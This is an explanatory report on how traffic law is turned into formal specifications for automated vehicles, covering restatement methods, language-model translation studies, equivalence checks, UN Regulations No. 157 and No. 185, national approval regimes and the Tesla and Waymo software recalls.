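1. Lawyers collect the rule, its exceptions, related provisions and court decisions.
2. Lawyers and engineers restate the rule in short, regular sentences that both can read.
3. They define each term, down to quantities that a car or a simulator can measure.
4. Engineers write the formula.
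5. Lawyers and engineers who did not write the formula review it against the original text.

In *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed a similar procedure for a Chinese rule against changing lanes several times in succession. They restated it to say that a car may not cross lane lines twice in the same direction within T seconds. They usually set T to 10 seconds and note that the rule remains subjective without such a number.

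The ten-second figure first appears in the restated rule, before anyone writes a formula. A reviewer who compares the formula only with the restated rule will find ten seconds in both and have no reason to question it. The reviewer therefore has to check the formula against the original text as well.

### Restating rules in structured English

A restatement does not have to use logical symbols. Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, propose a restricted form of English, developed at the University of Warwick. Its basic pattern is:

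IF *cause*, you MUST (or MUST NOT) *effect*, UNLESS *exception*

The cause can be a feature of the surroundings, a manoeuvre or another property such as visibility. The terms come, where possible, from standard vocabularies for describing driving conditions, so that testers can match rules to scenarios. The effect can be an action, such as slowing down, or a condition that follows the words "make sure that". A third form, "be aware that", covers statements such as "stopping distances are doubled". Irvine and colleagues note that nobody can verify an effect of this form, because awareness is not observable.

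A writer can follow the pattern and still be imprecise. Both "distance to junction is sufficient" and "distance to junction is greater than 10 m" are grammatical, but a program can evaluate only the second without further information.

The paper's worked examples show how easily a restatement changes a rule. Rule 162 of the UK Highway Code, on overtaking, says that drivers "should" make sure the road is "sufficiently clear ahead". In the Code, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks advice, although a court may take a breach of the advice into account. The restated rule changes "should" to "MUST" and "sufficiently clear" to "clear". A road with an oncoming car 800 metres away may be sufficiently clear for overtaking, but it isn't clear.

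Rule 236 forbids drivers to use fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced, and requires them to switch the lights off when visibility improves. Irvine and colleagues restate it in three parts. If there is fog but visibility is not seriously reduced, the driver must not turn the lights on. If there is fog and visibility is seriously reduced, the driver must turn them on. If visibility improves, the driver must turn them off.

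| Situation | Original rule | Restated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clear night, fog lights on | violated | satisfied, because there is no fog |
| Thick fog, fog lights off | satisfied | violated |
| Visibility in fog rises from 40 to 60 m, fog lights on | arguably satisfied, since visibility is still seriously reduced | impossible to satisfy: one part requires the lights on, another requires them off |

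The encoding has turned a permission into a duty and limited a general prohibition to fog, but a lawyer can find both changes by comparing two short English texts. This is the method's main advantage, since the changes would be much harder to notice in a temporal-logic formula.

### What the Scania team had to guess

Companies' own requirements can be as ambiguous as traffic law. *Post-Hoc Formal Verification of Automotive Software with Informal Requirements* (Ung, Lidström and colleagues) describes a project by the lorry manufacturer Scania and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The team wanted to prove that a software module for backup power steering met its 32 requirements, which engineers had written in English and pseudo-code (an informal imitation of a program).

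Five of the requirements concerned behaviour outside the module. For the other 27, the team agreed on an interpretation, isolated the part this module was responsible for, chose a suitable formal language and wrote the formula. This took about 40 hours of meetings with two to five people each, or roughly an hour and a half per requirement.

Where a requirement had both an English and a pseudo-code version, Ung and colleagues usually could not tell whether the two agreed. They resolved most ambiguities by reading the module's source code, assuming that it did what the engineers intended. This is risky if the purpose is to check the code, because a programming error can become part of the interpreted requirement, and the proof will then not detect it. They acknowledged this bias but did not consider it a major problem for their study.

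One requirement concerns a sensor that detects flow in the steering circuit. If the electric motor that produces the flow has been off for five seconds and the sensor reports flow for one second, the software must report a sensor failure. In the team's formula, the one second starts after the five seconds end, so the earliest report comes six seconds after the motor stops. Ung and colleagues consider it equally reasonable to let the one second overlap with the last of the five. If the sensor goes on reporting flow for 5.5 seconds after the motor stops, only the second reading requires the software to report a failure.

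Their formula also does not account for what the motor does during the final second. Suppose the motor has been off for a while, and the sensor wrongly reports flow just 0.1 seconds before the motor restarts. The formula then requires a failure report 0.9 seconds after the restart, even though the flow is real by then.

The team proved that the code met 21 of the 27 requirements. The other six all involved real-time limits, and closer study showed that the code did not meet them. After talking to engineers and looking at test results, the team concluded that the code was right and the requirements were wrong. Yet they found no reports of failed tests, evidently because the testers had written tests for what the software was supposed to do rather than what the document required.

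Ung and colleagues explain that engineers at the company supplement written requirements with emails and conversations. That may work within a company, but an outside assessor sees only the document. At the end of the project, the team could not conclude that the module was correct, partly because they did not know whether they had formalised the requirements correctly.

### Translation by language models

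Researchers have tried to automate formalisation with language models because doing it by hand is slow. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, gave several models two worked examples and asked them to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic step by step. The test set had 50 rules, mainly from German law and the Vienna Convention. GPT-4 translated 72.9% correctly, or 43.8% without the step-by-step reasoning. One difficult rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads". The "and" has to become "or" in the formula, because no car is at both at once, and only the GPT models got this right.

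Before the test, the researchers replaced vague phrases with concrete ones. For example, they wrongly turned the German duty to keep the vehicle under control into a speed below the maximum limit, which leaves out the duty to slow down in fog. GPT-4's score therefore measures how well it translated rules that people had already interpreted.

Later systems use more elaborate methods. *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents 16,000 pairs of sentences and formulas from areas such as driving and robotics, along with a system in which one model drafts a formula and a second revises it using similar examples. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to use separate tools for arithmetic and for converting units and durations. In *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), several model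 runs translate the same sentence and then revise their formulas where these disagree.

| System | Task | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manas and colleagues, with GPT-4 | Traffic rules to MTL | 72.9% | Same meaning as the reference formula, as judged by the researchers |
| Fang and colleagues | Technical sentences to STL | 55.9% | Match with the symbols of the reference formula |
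| Ye and colleagues | Engineering requirements to STL | 51.0% in English, 47.0% in Chinese | Match with the structure and numbers of the reference formula |
| Saha and colleagues | Robot instructions to LTL | 96.4% | Logical equivalence with the reference formula |

These percentages are not comparable, because the tasks and the scoring differ. When Ye and colleagues used automatic matching on the English requirements, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26% and their own model scored 51%. When people judged the meaning of the formulas in 100 cases, both models scored 53%. Automatic matching had rejected many correct formulas that used a different name or an equivalent structure.

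All four scores also depend on reference formulas that someone chose. Fang and colleagues illustrate their task with a robot that detects an obstacle and must then stay at least 1.5 metres away from it "for at least 30 consecutive seconds within the next 50 seconds". Their formula lets the 30 seconds begin at any time in the next 50, so they may end as late as second 80. Most readers would probably expect the whole 30 seconds to fall within the 50, so that they must begin by second 20. A robot that stays too close for 45 seconds and then keeps its distance for 30 satisfies the published formula but not this reading. A model that encoded this more natural reading would be marked wrong.

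Saha and colleagues found similar problems in existing test collections. One instruction reads "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. The reference formula also allows the robot to visit AP2 before AP1, although the word "first" suggests that it should not. They removed 60 sentences, 31% of two collections, because a strict and a loose reading gave different formulas. On one of these collections, their system's accuracy rose from 87.8% to 96.4% after they removed or reworded the ambiguous sentences. These changes make the test fairer, but the ambiguous sentences are the important ones for certification.

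Newer models will probably score higher, but even a perfect score would only show that a model's interpretations of the sentences match those in the test set.

### Requirements from Chinese traffic law

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, use a language model instead to find the legal provisions that apply in a given traffic scene. They divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions. They also built a hierarchy of 227 tags for features of a scene, such as a T-intersection or a work zone. A program retrieves a provision if the scene has every feature the provision is tagged with. A language model then sorts the retrieved provisions into things the car must do and things it must not do, and describes each in words.

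The model that assigned the tags found about 95% of those that applied, but roughly a quarter of the tags it assigned were wrong. An extra tag can stop the program from retrieving a provision that applies. For example, if a provision on work zones is wrongly tagged "motorway", the program will not retrieve it for a work zone in a city.

To evaluate the resulting requirements, the researchers wrote their own for 896 combinations of scene features and measured how many words the two versions shared. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, compared with at most 0.39 for the alternatives they tested. Word overlap is a weak measure of legal accuracy. If the correct requirement were "keep at least 50 metres behind the vehicle ahead", for example, a version with "at most" in place of "at least" would share nearly all its words but reverse the rule.

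| Derived requirement | Shared-word score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "keep at least 100 metres behind the vehicle ahead" | 0.89 | no |
| "do not follow closer than 50 metres" | 0.25 | yes |

Jian and colleagues also report scores of 0.59 and 0.70 on a measure that gives credit for paraphrases. They used their method to monitor 20 automated driving systems in a field test with 15 scenarios. The monitor flagged 85% of the systems for illegal manoeuvres across lane markings. Experts checked the monitor's results and found them accurate, which is better evidence than word overlap, though only for those scenarios.

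The derived requirements are sentences, not formulas, so engineers would still have to encode them.

### Finding a drive that separates two encodings

Two encodings are equivalent if they give the same verdict on every possible trace. Engineers can test this by having a solver search for a trace that satisfies one encoding and violates the other. A lawyer can then judge that trace without reading either formula.

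Take two of the encodings of a 50 km/h limit discussed earlier: "never above 52.5" and "not above 52.5 for more than 2 s". The solver treats the speed at each sample as an unknown and searches in both directions. No trace satisfies the first encoding and violates the second, because a car that never exceeds 52.5 km/h cannot exceed it for more than two seconds. In the other direction, the solver needs at least one sample above 52.5 but no period above it longer than two seconds. With one sample per second, the shortest such trace has two samples:

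| Time (s) | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 53 | 52 |

A single sample of 53 km/h would not be enough, because it violates the first encoding but the recording would end too early for a verdict under the second.

The question for the lawyer is whether a car has broken the speed limit if it is travelling at 53 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and is back at 52 km/h one second later. If it hasn't, the first encoding is too strict, and if it has, the second is too lenient. The lawyer might also say that the car was still speeding at 52 km/h, in which case both encodings are wrong. The search would never have produced a drive at a steady 52 km/h, because both encodings accept it. The shared tolerance came up only because the car happened to slow down to 52 km/h and not to 50.

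The lawyer's answer can also depend on which separating trace engineers present. A car that drops from 90 km/h to 52 km/h within a second separates the two encodings too, but a lawyer who would excuse 53 km/h may not excuse 90 km/h. Engineers should present both mild and extreme cases. If the lawyer accepts one case and rejects the other, neither encoding is right.

For formulas without numbers, a program can compare two formulas on all traces of any length. For formulas with speeds and durations, engineers often limit the search to traces up to a maximum length, so it can miss differences that take longer to appear. For example, every drive shorter than 30 seconds satisfies both "not above 52.5 for more than 30 s" and "not above 52.5 for more than 40 s", so a search limited to such drives would find no difference between them.

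Equivalence tests also catch errors in translating a requirement from one formal language to another. In the Scania project, if the speed and parking brake signals both fail, the software must continue to treat the vehicle as moving until the main control unit shuts down. The team's temporal-logic formula includes the condition that the control unit has not shut down, but the version they printed for the verification tool omits the "not". This may be only a misprint, but a solver comparing the two versions would have found it.

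### A formula against a state machine

Wan and colleagues checked their lane-change formula against a second description of the same rule, a state machine. A state machine is a diagram of the situations a car can be in, such as "has moved left in the last 10 seconds", and the events that take it from one situation to another. If the car crosses another line to the left within those 10 seconds, the state machine reports a violation.

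A program compared the formula with the state machine on every possible sequence of lane changes in 25-second drives sampled once a second. It examined 16,666,625 states and found no disagreement. The researchers also derived three properties from the state machine, including that a lane change in the opposite direction interrupts the sequence, and confirmed that the formula had all three.

To find out whether the method could detect a mistake, they repeated it with a simpler formula, under which a car may not cross a line if it has crossed another in the same direction within the last 10 seconds. The program found a drive on which the two descriptions disagree:

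| Move within 10 seconds | Simpler formula | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Left | lawful | lawful |
| Right | lawful | lawful |
| Left again | violation | lawful |

Wan and colleagues treat the simpler formula as wrong, though a lawyer might prefer it, because weaving left, right and left again within 10 seconds is arguably at least as disruptive as moving left twice. The comparison raised a good question, but the researchers had already answered it when they drew the state machine.

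They conclude that their formula is consistent with the natural-language traffic rule, but their result supports only the narrower claim that the formula agrees with their state machine. For instance, both use the same 10-second figure. If a court considered five seconds enough, both would be wrong, and the program would still find no disagreement between them.

### Virginia's driving laws

Saha and colleagues applied their system to 108 sections of Virginia's driving laws for which no reference formulas exist. They used two language models, each at two levels of randomness, producing four formulas for each section. All four used the same list of 352 predicates, which another language model had written.

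The four formulas were equivalent in only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% for a collection of robot instructions. This suggests that a single translation of a section of traffic law deserves little trust. The 25% figure does not measure how ambiguous the law is, because some of the differences must be errors.

The system then searches for traces that satisfy some of the formulas but violate others, has a language model judge whether each trace complies with the law, and sends the results back for revision. Within eight rounds, it settled on a formula for 107 of the 108 sections. This convergence is weaker evidence than it seems, because each model run receives the other runs' formulas during revision.

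One of the 107 formulas was true on every trace. For each of the other 106, people examined one of the shortest traces that violated it. In 89 cases (84%), a majority agreed that the trace also broke the law. Saha and colleagues describe this agreement as necessary but not sufficient for a formula to be correct. The check can reveal that a formula forbids lawful behavior, but not that it permits unlawful behavior.

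Their main example has this second fault. When an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren and lights on, Virginia requires other drivers to move to the edge of the road and stop until it has passed. They must do so "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", which the formula encodes as "eventually". A car that ignores an ambulance and stops at the roadside ten minutes later satisfies the formula. In traces that violate the formula, the car never stops. That does break the law, so the human reviewers would have had no reason to object.

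The fixed list of predicates also causes a problem when a single predicate stands for a whole offence. Virginia's section on aggressive driving lists several kinds of conduct, such as speeding and following too closely, which the formula reduces to "always, not aggressive driving". The formula has no obvious logical flaw, but whoever programs the predicate has to do all the interpretation.

### Contradictions, examples and plain language

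A consistency check searches for situations where no behaviour satisfies all the rules at once. It would find the contradiction in the restated fog-light rule, but only if it considers drives in which fog thins while visibility is still seriously reduced. A program that looks for just one drive that satisfies all the rules will find a drive on a clear day and report no problem. Consistent rules can also be wrong. For example, if an engineer types 500 instead of 50 for a speed limit, the rules may become easier to satisfy together.

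Engineers can also test an encoding on example scenarios labelled as lawful or unlawful by a lawyer, preferably one who has not seen the formula. This compares the encoding directly with a legal judgement, but only for the chosen examples. An encoding that gives the wrong verdict in 5% of situations still has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right in a random sample of 20. It takes 59 random examples to reduce this chance below 5%. Fewer may be enough if the engineers choose cases near a threshold, or traces on which two candidate encodings disagree.

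Lawyers can also review an encoding if someone translates it back into ordinary language. In *You Take the High Road, and I’ll Take the Low Road*, Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026) use a language model to convert the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can execute. The model's output varied between attempts when it had only general instructions, so they added a worked example. People without training in logic can read the resulting program directly, which avoids the need for a separate translation that could differ from it.

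A readable sentence can still hide a bad definition. "The road is clear" reads the same to a lawyer whether the program behind it checks the next 30 metres or the next 300. If a language model translates a temporal-logic formula back into English and recognises the rule, it may write what the law requires instead of what the formula means. For example, it might describe the Virginia formula as a duty to pull over and wait until the emergency vehicle has passed. A program that translates each operator literally would produce clumsier English, but a lawyer who read "at some later time" would notice the missing deadline.

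### Independent encodings

A certification body could have two teams encode the same rule separately and then use a solver to find drives on which the two encodings give different verdicts. The speeding experiment with 52 programmers and the first round of the Virginia study suggest there would be many such drives. To make the formulas comparable, the teams would have to agree on the signals, such as speed and position, but they should not discuss thresholds or exceptions beforehand.

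If each team misreads one rule in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread about one rule in a hundred. But their mistakes are likely to be related. Two teams that rely on the same legal commentary may copy the same error from it, and two teams that use the same language model may receive the same faulty draft. If both misread a rule, the solver will still find a difference unless they misread it the same way. The method also roughly doubles the work of writing the encodings, so it makes most sense for rules with vague terms or serious consequences.

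None of these checks can show which side of a disagreement is right. At Scania, the team could ask the engineers what the steering software was supposed to do, and the company could correct its own requirements. A manufacturer cannot correct a traffic rule. Its lawyers can give an opinion on whether driving at 53 km/h for one second breaks a 50 km/h limit, but an authority or a court does not have to accept it.

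## Who interprets the rules under current approval law

Approval law for automated driving mostly refers to traffic rules without interpreting them. The manufacturer therefore interprets them first, in its software and test criteria. An approval authority can reject that interpretation before the vehicle goes on sale, and a court can still reject it years later. The manufacturer's freedom depends largely on how many numerical values the regulation specifies.

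### Formulas and gaps in UN Regulation No. 157

The first UN regulation for an ADS, No. 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver attends to something else. It has applied since 22 January 2021, according to UN treaty records. These systems perform the whole driving task while they are active, although Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, groups them with driver assistance.

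Clause 5.1.2 requires the active system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. The clause neither lists those rules nor explains how to test compliance. For a few situations, however, the regulation has its own formula. If a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

v_rel / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The clock starts when the other car's front wheel is 30 cm past the lane marking. A system can meet this requirement if it starts to brake within 0.35 seconds and then slows at 6 m/s². For a speed difference of 30 km/h, the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. A collision after a cut-in at 9 metres therefore counts against the system, but one after a cut-in at 8 metres does not.

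The regulation specifies minimum following distances only for speeds up to 60 km/h, in a table that rises to 1.6 seconds (26.7 metres) at 60 km/h. A later amendment raised the maximum speed of these systems to 130 km/h without extending the table. Above 60 km/h, the system must keep the minimum distance that applies in the country of operation. At 108 km/h in Germany, an assessor must therefore apply a rule that gives no number, and the encodings of that rule discussed earlier require anything from 11 to 103 metres.

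Under the regulation, the system should also avoid any crash that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided, and the guidance models that driver numerically. In the original model, the driver begins to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising the danger and reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, each extra half second of reaction time in the model would add 8.3 metres to the distance within which a crash counts as unavoidable. The amended guidance includes a second model, in which the driver also brakes gently in advance, so the regulation now has two encodings of the same driver.

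### The wording of the two 2026 texts

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and the Global Technical Regulation, which cover automated driving in general. The number 185 replaced a placeholder in the final draft, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

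The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, quotes the central requirements from the January draft of the global regulation. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary the law firm Shoosmiths wrote after the vote, lists the same requirements for the UN Regulation.

| Subject | Requirement | What an encoder has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules | The ADS "shall comply with traffic rules" under the relevant law of the area. | Every term, threshold and exception |
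| Collisions | "The driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions." | A definition of "cause" |
| Level of safety | "At least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" | A model of that driver |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS is safe | A pass criterion for each claim |

None of these requirements contains a number. Drafting papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs mention a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s², but it appears in an annex table.

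The draft requires compliance with traffic rules "in accordance with the application of relevant law". The more natural reading is that this phrase only identifies which jurisdiction's law applies. But a manufacturer might argue that "application" includes enforcement practice, so that a car driving at 53 km/h under a 50 km/h limit complies wherever the police would ignore it.

"Cause" is harder to encode. Suppose an ADS is driving at 50 km/h when a cyclist swerves into its lane 10 metres ahead. Even if the car brakes immediately at 8 m/s², it needs 12 metres to stop. The collision violates "always, no contact" but satisfies an encoding that excuses collisions the car could not avoid after the swerve. If the cyclist had been wobbling for five seconds beforehand, the car could be at fault under a third encoding for not slowing down earlier. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that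 an absolute ban ignores blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping. It also cites a footnote in the draft acknowledging how complex causation is.

The definition of a road user is also unsettled. In May 2026, experts considered a proposal from Sentient Futures to include animals among "other road users". Some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question until July. The duty to report accidents also depends on definitions, because the draft's injury threshold refers to "medical attention". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says this could include seeking a bandage at a pharmacy.

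UN rules for driver assistance, published by EUR-Lex, impose a weaker duty than the "shall comply" wording of the new ADS texts. When a driver assistance system initiates a manoeuvre, it must "be designed to" follow national traffic rules. The UN rules use this phrase for requirements that are easier to verify by examining the design than by observing the system's performance. A single recorded violation does not prove that the designers failed to aim for compliance. Read strictly, however, the ADS texts make every violation a breach, even one that lasts a fraction of a second.

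In practice, an authority encounters the manufacturer's interpretations of the rules in the safety case, because any compliance rate in it depends on the manufacturer's formulas. A type approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation, but under the global regulation the reviewer depends on the jurisdiction, according to Inside Global Tech. A reviewer who looks only at the compliance rate accepts the manufacturer's encoding without examining it.

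### Entry into force

As of early December 2026, UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent formal notice of it to the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It would then enter into force on the date of adoption, around the end of January 2027. This timetable conflicts with a June report by UN News that the new rules would enter into force in about a month.

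The regulation will bind each party to the 1958 agreement unless that party objects or gives notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation. According to Inside Global Tech, the EU, Japan and South Korea are among the places that use such regulations for type approval.

The Global Technical Regulation does not bind manufacturers until a party to the 1998 agreement, such as the United States, China or Canada, writes it into national law. The United States voted for the regulation, as NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) confirms, but the vote did not change what American manufacturers must do.

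### One approval for several traffic codes

Countries that apply a UN regulation recognise each other's approvals. This works well for brakes, because a stopping distance is the same in every country. Traffic rules differ between countries, so an approval authority may have to judge whether a car obeys foreign traffic law that the authority has no experience of enforcing.

At the January 2026 drafting session, Switzerland asked whether the competencies the draft requires of approval authorities also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative said they apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The expert on traffic law is therefore supposed to be in the granting country, even though the car may drive elsewhere. The drafting group has listed a review of the mutual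 recognition provisions as future work.

A 2021 draft of the EU approval form, annotated by European Commission officials (European Commission, 2021), has an entry for the member states and areas where the ADS was assessed for compliance with local traffic rules. The entry at least shows which traffic codes the assessment covered. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) considers an audit of the manufacturer alone insufficient for checking compliance with another country's rules. It wants real driving tests in each country and physical checks that the car recognises a border and adapts.

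In the earlier example, a gap of 58 metres at 108 km/h satisfied the half-speedometer rule but not the two-second rule. If two neighbouring authorities each encoded a different one of these rules, a car crossing into the two-second jurisdiction would have to drop back by 2 metres. An audit might confirm that the software contains both rules, but only a drive across the border would show whether it switches between them in time.

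### The Guidance and Interpretation Document

Regulators are drafting a Guidance and Interpretation Document to help authorities and manufacturers apply both texts consistently. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes it as a table that sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the document is meant to support the requirements "without introducing new obligations".

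One entry concerns the requirement that an ADS must not unreasonably disrupt traffic. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a revision that the United Kingdom proposed in April 2026 to clarify that normal interaction is acceptable. Under the proposal, an ADS may join a motorway from a slip road, slow down for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though other drivers have to adapt their speed.

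This rules out the encoding "the ADS never makes another vehicle slow down", which almost every car joining a busy motorway would violate. But such examples do not specify how hard the other driver may have to brake. If an ADS joins a motorway and makes the car behind brake at 2 m/s², the manoeuvre is disruptive under a limit of 1 m/s² and acceptable under a limit of 3 m/s². The guidance could set a limit, but a manufacturer could then object that the number is a new obligation.

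After the September 2026 session, the drafting body sent the document to the UN forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If both timetables hold, authorities will be able to grant approvals under Regulation No. 185 about two months before they have the agreed guidance. Some countries had wanted to finish the guidance earlier, but others feared that changing the schedule would jeopardise their national consultations.

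The EU already has a similar document for its own regulation on fully automated vehicles. In it, the European Commission (2025) explains how to comply with the requirements and provide evidence.

### National law in late 2026

| Jurisdiction | Who judges the vehicle before release | What guides the decision |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A member state's approval authority | Scenarios and some parameters in EU regulations |
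| Germany | The federal vehicle authority, plus a state authority for the operating area | A statutory duty to obey traffic law, with a procedure for conflicts |
| Great Britain | The Secretary of State for Transport | The standard of a careful and competent driver |
| China | Government bodies | Detailed test criteria, with mandatory standards in preparation |
| United States | The manufacturer | No federal standard for how an ADS drives |

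**European Union.** Since 2022, EU law has allowed approval of fully automated vehicles for certain uses, up to 1,500 registrations per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows approval of unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, in which the car drives itself to a parking space. It divides interpretation between the approval authority, which sets the pass and fail criteria, and the manufacturer, which specifies the safety distance, the maximum speed (up to 30 km/h) and the "smallest relevant object".

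The manufacturer's choices affect what the tests can find. In one test, an object stands beside the car's path, closer than the safety distance the manufacturer has specified, and the car must react proportionately. If that distance is 50 cm, the car must react to an object 40 cm away, but if it is 30 cm, the car does not have to react to the same object.

The definition of the smallest relevant object is more troubling. It covers only the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system "is able to detect and react to". If a system cannot detect a crawling infant, the definition excludes the infant, and the tests use something larger. But another clause requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, whatever their size. The authority sets the pass criteria and can demand additional scenarios, so a careful authority can close the gap by requiring a small enough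 test dummy.

The same regulation requires a test of whether the car yields to a vehicle that reaches a junction "approximately at the same time". A tester who schedules the other vehicle to arrive two seconds after the car may not be testing the duty to yield.

Germany's 2021 amendments to the Road Traffic Act require an autonomous vehicle to comply by itself with the traffic rules that apply to drivers. If it can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal-risk state, normally a stop in a safe place. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to release it. In the earlier example of a broken-down vehicle and a solid line, a planner that ranks progress above lane keeping would cross the line on its own, whereas the German statute requires the vehicle to stop and get the supervisor's approval first.

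This procedure leaves the developer fewer priorities to set, but the software must still detect that the manoeuvre would be unlawful. If its encoding of the solid-line rule includes an exception for obstacles that is not in the written rule, the software detects no conflict and never contacts the supervisor.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be able to travel autonomously, "safely and legally". A vehicle travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Suppose an ADS commits three brief infractions in 1,000 hours of simulation. It would violate an encoding that requires compliance at every moment. The Act sets no maximum rate, so the ADS could still satisfy the British test if the Secretary of State considers its rate acceptable.

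The Act's safety standard refers to careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) explains that this is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. When an earlier government proposed the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. In later workshops, members of the public often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous and tended to describe such a driver by behaviour rather than statistics.

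Judging a fleet by its driving behaviour can lead to a different conclusion from judging it by its crash statistics. A fleet might have fewer crashes than careful human drivers and still pass cyclists more closely than any of them would. The department rejects a higher standard partly because industry told it that no such standard has been defined or can be measured, but there is no agreed way to measure "careful and competent" driving either.

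A statement of safety principles will guide the Secretary of State's decision on each vehicle and the annual assessment of the whole fleet. The government proposed ten principles, and its consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

**China.** A research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, which also oversees the traffic police, has written 398 criteria for testing compliance with traffic rules. The criteria cover 12 core driving tasks, according to UNECE's *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025), and China is using them in a pilot project for cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to the driver. The government is also drafting mandatory national standards that will add detail to the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops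 first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

With common criteria, manufacturers do not each have to interpret the rules themselves, and their results are easier to compare. But a mistake in one of the 398 criteria affects every vehicle tested against it.

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle safety, while states and localities write traffic law. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that a general duty to obey traffic rules is not objective enough for self-certification, because traffic laws vary between states and often call for judgement. It adds that regulating a different software version for every jurisdiction would be impracticable.

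The first argument is strong, because two manufacturers could certify the same behaviour under different readings of "sufficiently clear" without either being obviously wrong. The second is weaker, because an ADS has to follow local law, so its developer needs to know the local rules anyway. The Alliance would base the requirement on the absence of unreasonable risk, but that term is no more objective than the traffic rules it would replace. Its other proposal, measurable criteria for particular scenarios, fits American law better.

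NHTSA announced its rulemaking on ADS performance on 10 March 2026 and expects it to produce at least one federal standard. Because such a standard must be objective, the United States could end up with more numerical driving rules than countries that apply the UN Regulation.

### Recalls of Tesla and Waymo software

No federal standard specifies how a car must behave at a stop sign, but NHTSA can seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk. It did so twice over Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" beta software. The software was driver assistance, not an ADS, because a human had to supervise it, but it determined how the car behaved at junctions.

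In October 2020, Tesla introduced a function that let cars roll through some stop signs. Tesla's recall report listed the conditions:

- The driver had switched the function on.
- Every road into the junction had a stop sign.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- The software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

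Tesla's function in effect encoded the duty to stop with an added exception that state traffic codes do not contain for cars. A car that crossed an empty junction at 5 mph satisfied Tesla's conditions but broke the law. Many human drivers do the same, so the function resembled the thresholds that researchers derive from recorded traffic.

After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it, so the objection was to the behaviour Tesla had chosen to allow.

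A similar tolerance can remain in a test program. The stop-sign rule in the evaluator by Hajieghrary and colleagues allows speeds up to 0.5 m/s (1.1 mph). It would detect a car rolling through at 5 mph but pass one that slows to 1 mph without stopping.

The second recall, in February 2023, covered 362,758 cars. NHTSA was concerned about how the software handled yellow lights, turn-only lanes, stop signs and changes in the speed limit. At stop signs, one concern was how long the car stood still. A car that is stationary for 0.3 seconds satisfies a formal rule such as "eventually, speed is zero", though an observer might not notice the stop. NHTSA was also concerned about a setting that let drivers choose a speed above the limit, which built a tolerance for speeding into the software.

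Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall and changed the software anyway. No court or formal decision established which readings of the rules were correct, so another manufacturer could learn little from the case about, for example, how long a stop has to last.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 of its driverless cars because they could pass school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In the incident that led NHTSA to investigate, the car stopped, then drove around the bus while the bus's red lights were still flashing. That drive would satisfy "stop when approaching a stopped school bus" but violate "stop and wait until the lights go off". Nothing public shows that Waymo used the first formula, but the car would have passed a test suite that did.

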